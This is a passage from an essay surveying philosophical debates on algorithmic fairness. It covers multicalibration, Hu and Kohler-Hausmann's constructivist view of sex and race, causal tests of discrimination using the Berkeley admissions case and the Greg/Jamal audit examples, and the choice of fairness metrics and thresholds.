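This suggests checking many more groups. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be accurate for every group in a collection, and the groups may overlap. In Roth and Tolbert's version, the average score in each group must be within a small tolerance of the share of its members who have the outcome. An algorithm can meet this requirement by repeatedly finding a group where the scores are off and correcting them. Each correction lowers the average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the rarest group gets smaller.

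Roth and Tolbert accept that this doesn't solve the reference class problem for one person. Their claim is about the problem "at scale", which arises when two models both fit every group anyone has checked and still disagree substantially about many people. Suppose a court has Hu's algorithm, which gives everyone 0.8, and a rival that gives women 0.675 and men 0.925. Both have the correct average for each race and each age, but their scores differ by 0.125 for everyone. Roth and Tolbert would use the disagreement to define a new group to check, the people to whom Hu's algorithm gives the higher score. These are the women, and 67.5% of them have the outcome, so the data are evidence for the rival and against Hu's algorithm.

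The method works in general. We take everyone whose two scores differ by more than ε and split them into two groups, according to which model scores them higher. At least one of these groups must be fairly large. In that group, the models' average scores differ by more than ε, so at least one average must be more than ε/2 from the true rate. We correct a model whose average is that far off and repeat. Ignoring constant factors, Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 records would bring two reasonably good models to within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people.

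Emily might be among the other 5%. Two models can also agree and both be wrong. If both ignored sex and gave everyone 0.8, the procedure would find no disagreement and stop without detecting the gap between men and women. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which is about skin cancer detection, points out two practical limits: multicalibration checks only groups chosen in advance, and methods of this kind typically need at least tens of thousands of samples.

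Hu's paper came before Roth and Tolbert's, but it discusses multicalibration and an earlier paper by Roth, Tolbert and Scott Weinstein that presented the same procedure. Hu grants that such methods make individual predictions more likely to be correct. But some groups will remain miscalibrated as long as the algorithm makes errors, and without a solution to the reference class problem Hu sees no guarantee that two people's scores mean the same thing. Hu is right that there is no guarantee, but treats comparability as all or nothing when it comes in degrees. A judge who knows that no sizeable group in the data has a rate far from its average score has better reason to compare Emily with Jamal than one who knows only that the scores are calibrated by race.

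Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, goes further and suggests that we need not treat the reference class problem as a problem. For Höltgen, probabilities are useful because they let us predict how many events in a set will occur, and so how well a policy will turn out overall. A bank that lends to 100 people who each have an 80% chance of repaying can plan for 20 defaults without deciding which reference class is right for any of them. This explains why a bank would want calibrated scores, but it doesn't help Emily, whose chance of the outcome is lower than her score indicates if she is classed as a woman and matches her score if she is classed as a white person.

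## Why Hu turns to social and political theory

The arguments so far concern what a statistic can show about groups such as men and women, and take the groups themselves for granted. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, ask what these groups are. They argue that most work on algorithmic fairness treats a sex or racial group as a set of people who share a trait, usually without defending the assumption. In their view, we can't meaningfully debate fairness to a group until we have an account of what kind of group it is. Welfare economics, Hu's earlier proposal, doesn't provide that account.

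### The Berkeley admissions case

Their main example is a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, the gap disappeared, and women sometimes did slightly better. The overall gap arose because women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. The invented figures below produce the same overall rates with only two departments.

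| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to department X, which admits 60% | 600 | 375 |
| Applied to department Y, which admits 20% | 400 | 625 |
| Admitted to X | 360 | 225 |
| Admitted to Y | 80 | 125 |
| Admitted overall | 440/1,000 = 44% | 350/1,000 = 35% |

A metric that compares admission rates across the university shows a nine-point gap between men and women, while one that compares them within departments shows no gap. Both calculations are correct. To decide whether Berkeley treated women unfairly, we have to know whether women's choice of department excuses the gap, which we can't determine from the admissions figures.

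Many researchers turn to causal models at this point. In a diagram by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, one path runs directly from sex to admission, and another runs through choice of department. Pearl treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination. To measure it, we let everyone apply to the department they would have chosen anyway and change only the sex on the form. In the invented example this changes no one's chances of admission, so by this test there is no discrimination.

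This method assumes that the arrows are modular, which means that we could change one of them while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people tend to think of mathematics as a subject for men. Pearl's diagram treats such facts as effects of sex, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that many of them partly *constitute* sex as a social status. A water molecule consists of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, and if we remove one hydrogen atom, we no longer have water. The atoms don't cause the molecule in the way that a thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later.

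Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to make the point easier to see. A causal diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of going to Mass on Sunday. If the arrows were modular, every Catholic could go to synagogue on Saturday instead, and "Catholic" would keep its present meaning and all its other effects. One person who stops going to Mass doesn't change Catholicism, but if every Catholic made this switch, it would become a different religion. Similarly, if men and women applied to mathematics departments at equal rates, being a woman would no longer mean quite what it means now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore doubt that how women are treated in such a world can show whether an admissions process discriminates in ours.

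### Earlobes and the moral argument

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that we need something like this theory of sex to explain why sex discrimination worries us, though they don't fully defend the theory. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't the same kind of wrong as rejecting women. It would become that kind of wrong if earlobes affected people's lives as sex does, so that teachers steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers expected less of them.

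An auditor could check whether an algorithm satisfies equalized odds for people with attached and detached earlobes, and the calculation would be the same as for men and women. Our reasons for caring about the second comparison and not the first come from outside the formula.

It is less clear that the example shows what sex *is*. Doctors worry about smoking because it causes cancer, but cancer isn't part of what smoking is. Someone could likewise hold that sex is a bodily trait, and that sex discrimination is especially bad because of how societies have treated people with that trait. Similarly, some philosophers who deny that races exist say there are still racialized groups, made up of people whom others treat as belonging to a race, and that discrimination can target those groups.

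Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that acting on someone's sex is not always wrongful, and that we need a moral theory to determine when it is. Their account of sex therefore doesn't decide the Berkeley case, but it rules out deciding it by counting only the direct arrow as discrimination.

### Which Greg?

Hu had already criticized causal tests in a two-part 2019 essay. The first part, *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World), discusses a well-known audit study in which employers received résumés that differed only in names, such as Greg and Jamal. Hu argues that if race were only a surface trait, preferring Gregs would be wrong only because it was irrational, and a study of whether employers prefer Katies to Claires would be at least as interesting. Researchers chose Greg and Jamal because of what those names mean in a society with a history of racial inequality.

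The second part, Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), takes up a more flexible method, which removes the effects of race that travel along "unfair" paths and keeps the rest. Suppose Jamal is a black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly black high school. To find out whether an employer treated Jamal fairly, the method needs a white counterpart to compare him with. Hu describes three:

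| Counterpart | School | Grade average | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Greg | Jamal's school | 3.7 | None |
| Second Greg | Jamal's school | 3.9 | Gap between black and white students at that school |
| Third Greg | A mostly white school nearby | 3.82 | Nationwide gap |

Each adjustment uses a real gap, so the causal facts don't determine which Greg is the right one. Hu concludes that we first judge which outcomes are wrongfully biased and then draw our causal diagrams to match. Someone who wants a racially just procedure should therefore start by asking what outcomes it would produce.

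This seems right about the choice between Gregs, but moral judgments can also depend on causes. A person who sees nothing wrong with Berkeley's overall gap might reconsider after learning that school counselors had discouraged girls from studying mathematics. Hu allows that causal thinking can inform our judgments about racial equality. It is also hard to start from outcomes when people disagree about which outcomes are just, and this disagreement is one reason people look for fair procedures.

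### When is acting on a correlate of race acting on race?

A lender's algorithm may exclude race but still use a borrower's neighborhood, which is closely correlated with race in a segregated city. Hu (2024), in *What Is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on such a factor is a decision based on race. Almost any prediction would be based on race if every correlated factor counted, but if none did, a lender could turn away most black applicants and truthfully say that race played no part.

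Hu rejects answering the question by sorting the causal effects of race, and proposes a "thick constructivist" account, on which to belong to a race is to occupy a certain social position because of particular physical traits. A set of statistical regularities describes that position, and someone who acts on the correlations that make it up is acting on race. For example, living in an area that banks long refused to serve may be part of what it is to be black in a particular city. A lender that penalizes applicants for living there would then be acting on race, whatever its managers intended. But if black applicants in one month's data happened to own more green cars, a lender that used car color would not be acting on race, because the coincidence is unrelated to anyone's social position.

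An old legal case shows how hard it can be to separate race from its correlates. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* recounts how a US court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood" was legally white. The question mentioned the man's caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace, and the Supreme Court answered no. Judges were deciding the man's race partly from features that a computer scientist might now call proxies for it. This fits Hu's account but doesn't prove it, since the judges could have used those features only as evidence of his race.

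The main difficulty is saying *which* regularities make up a race. Income, schooling and arrest rates all differ by race in the United States. If all of them belong to the social position of being black, a bank that asks about income is acting on race. Hu could accept this, given the earlier concession that acting on a status isn't always wrongful. But then a finding that a bank acted on race would no longer show that it did anything wrong, and judging whether it did would depend mostly on the moral theory. Hu is still pursuing the question of what it is to act on the basis of race, in a forthcoming article listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work.

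### Can causal models survive?

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept for the sake of argument that social facts partly constitute race, and still model race as a cause. They compare race to color, using the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. We can't put "red" and "crimson" in one causal diagram as separate causes, because we can't change a card from red to blue without changing its shade. But we can draw one diagram for colors and another for shades, and state which shades count as red. Race would go in the first kind of diagram, and names, appearance, ancestry and schooling in the second. The arrows have to be modular only within each diagram.

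This works well if every way of changing the details has roughly the same effect. The bird pecks at crimson and scarlet alike, so it makes sense to say that red causes the pecking. With race, the effects may differ. Suppose that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé lowers the callback rate from 12% to 8%, while changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically black university, lowers it from 12% to 11%. We would have to decide how to combine the two results into one effect of race, and Mossé and colleagues say this decision depends partly on what we think makes discrimination wrong.

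They find the same mixture of facts and values in a 2020 Supreme Court case about a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would have lost hers too. Both sides could agree about what the employer would have done in each case and still disagree about whether firing him was sex discrimination.

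Mossé and colleagues have a good answer to one claim in the 2020 paper, that only diagrams of constitutive relations let us debate discrimination on the right terms. Their models can represent those relations, and researchers can even use them to ask how someone would have fared if society had constructed race differently. But Mossé and colleagues don't claim to have settled which comparisons matter, so their work doesn't support the idea that a statistic could settle that question.

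By 2024 the two sides were fairly close. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine studies that try to measure the effect of *perceiving* someone's race. They say that empirical tests of discrimination are neither impossible nor misguided. But they argue that any such test needs a sociological theory of what race is and a moral theory of fair treatment in light of it, and that researchers rarely state either. For instance, if reading the name "Jamal" changes how an employer sees the rest of a résumé, a researcher has to say whether that change is part of perceiving race or something to control for.

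Economists have begun to build such theories into their measurements. In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, Rose (2022) recommends measuring how far two people differ in perceived social identity before comparing how others treat them. If only half of employers think that a name belongs to a black applicant, a small average gap in callbacks could hide a large gap among the employers who do. But in the abstract of an April 2026 talk, *Racial difference and difference-making*, Hu describes a deeper problem: defining race by many social differences is in tension with treating it as a cause, since a cause is supposed to make a difference when other things are equal.

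### The politics of fairness

Hu's interest in the politics of algorithms, already clear in the 2018 interview, led to a 2021 article on whether "tech ethics" challenges the power of technology companies or serves it. Critics had accused companies of "ethics-washing", or using moral language to avoid regulation. Hu argued that companies and ethicists depend on each other, because companies need ethicists to keep the public's goodwill and ethicists need companies to adopt their proposals. Hu, who had taken part in the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness, worried that researchers who want influence end up asking what companies will agree to instead of what justice requires.

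Hu compared this with the history of human rights, drawing on the historian Samuel Moyn. In 1974 poorer countries proposed a New International Economic Order, which would have redistributed wealth and given each nation one vote in global decisions. When that project failed, a more modest human rights movement took its place, and powerful governments found its language easy to adopt. In the 1980s a US official responsible for human rights defended the record of El Salvador's military government while its forces were killing civilians. But Hu didn't think tech ethics had to go the same way. A company that promises to behave ethically has admitted that the public may judge it by moral standards, and Google's employees had already pressed the company into dropping bids for military contracts.

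This argument by analogy can't show that fairness metrics in particular have held back reform. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan offers more direct evidence in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He writes that companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. One tool gave the same video interview a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. A tool with this flaw might still treat racial groups equally. But Narayanan grants that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay bigger ones.

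The "category error" in Narayanan's title is looking for fairness in an algorithm rather than in the whole institution that uses it. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been. Checking the scores alone would not have revealed this. Hu's former co-author Ben Green makes a related proposal, "substantive" algorithmic fairness, which involves starting from existing social hierarchies and asking what reforms would reduce them and whether an algorithm would help. For bail, that might mean detaining fewer people instead of equalizing the errors in deciding whom to detain.

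Hu focuses on discrimination and wants a better theory of it. Narayanan considers that focus too narrow, since jailing people for crimes they might commit could be unjust even with no racial disparity. He also thinks democratic politics, not scholarship, should decide how much disparity is acceptable.

Hu applies the demand for justification to human institutions as well. In the abstract of an October 2024 talk, *What Is New, and What Is Old, in Fairness and Machine Learning*, Hu warns that critics of algorithms tend to treat ordinary bureaucracies as if they were politically neutral. Hu argues that once a feasible alternative exists, the people who run the existing system have to justify keeping it. This could apply to bail. In one simulation that Narayanan cites, courts using algorithmic predictions could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime, and reduced racial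 disparities too. Judges who keep jailing the larger number owe the public a reason, but it doesn't follow that they should adopt the algorithm, since they could also release more people without one.

### Thresholds and audits

An agency has to decide whom to detain before philosophers agree about race, and an auditor needs something to measure. Hu acknowledges this pressure in *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, noting that the law "must, at the end of the day, do something". That helps explain why methods that avoid moral disputes are so attractive. Hu's own work gives less practical help than one might hope. For instance, the 2020 paper recommends diagrams of what constitutes a group but doesn't supply a finished one for sex that an auditor could use.

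One reasonable approach is to choose metrics by context, as Reich and Vijaykumar expected people to do. A false positive in a bail hearing can put a harmless person in jail, so a court has a strong reason to compare false positive rates. In cancer screening, a missed case may be fatal, so false negative rates matter more. A lender that sets interest rates by risk score should check calibration, because borrowers whose scores overstate their risk will pay too much.

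Thresholds can be chosen in a similar way. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. For example, if wrongful detention is 19 times as bad as wrongful release, the threshold under Reich and Vijaykumar's formula is 0.95. A court whose highest score is 0.8 would detain nobody on the basis of the scores.

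These choices rest on moral and social judgments, so they are compatible with Hu's position. But an agency could abuse them by picking whichever metric makes it look best. Publishing the reasons for the choice would help, as would following Narayanan's advice to use metrics as diagnostics and never as constraints. An auditor at Berkeley could report admission rates within departments, to check the admissions committees, and across the university, to check how it distributes places. In the invented example, if the university gave department Y enough places to admit 40% of its applicants, the overall gap would fall from 9 points to 4.5, even though the committees treated men and women alike both before and after the change.
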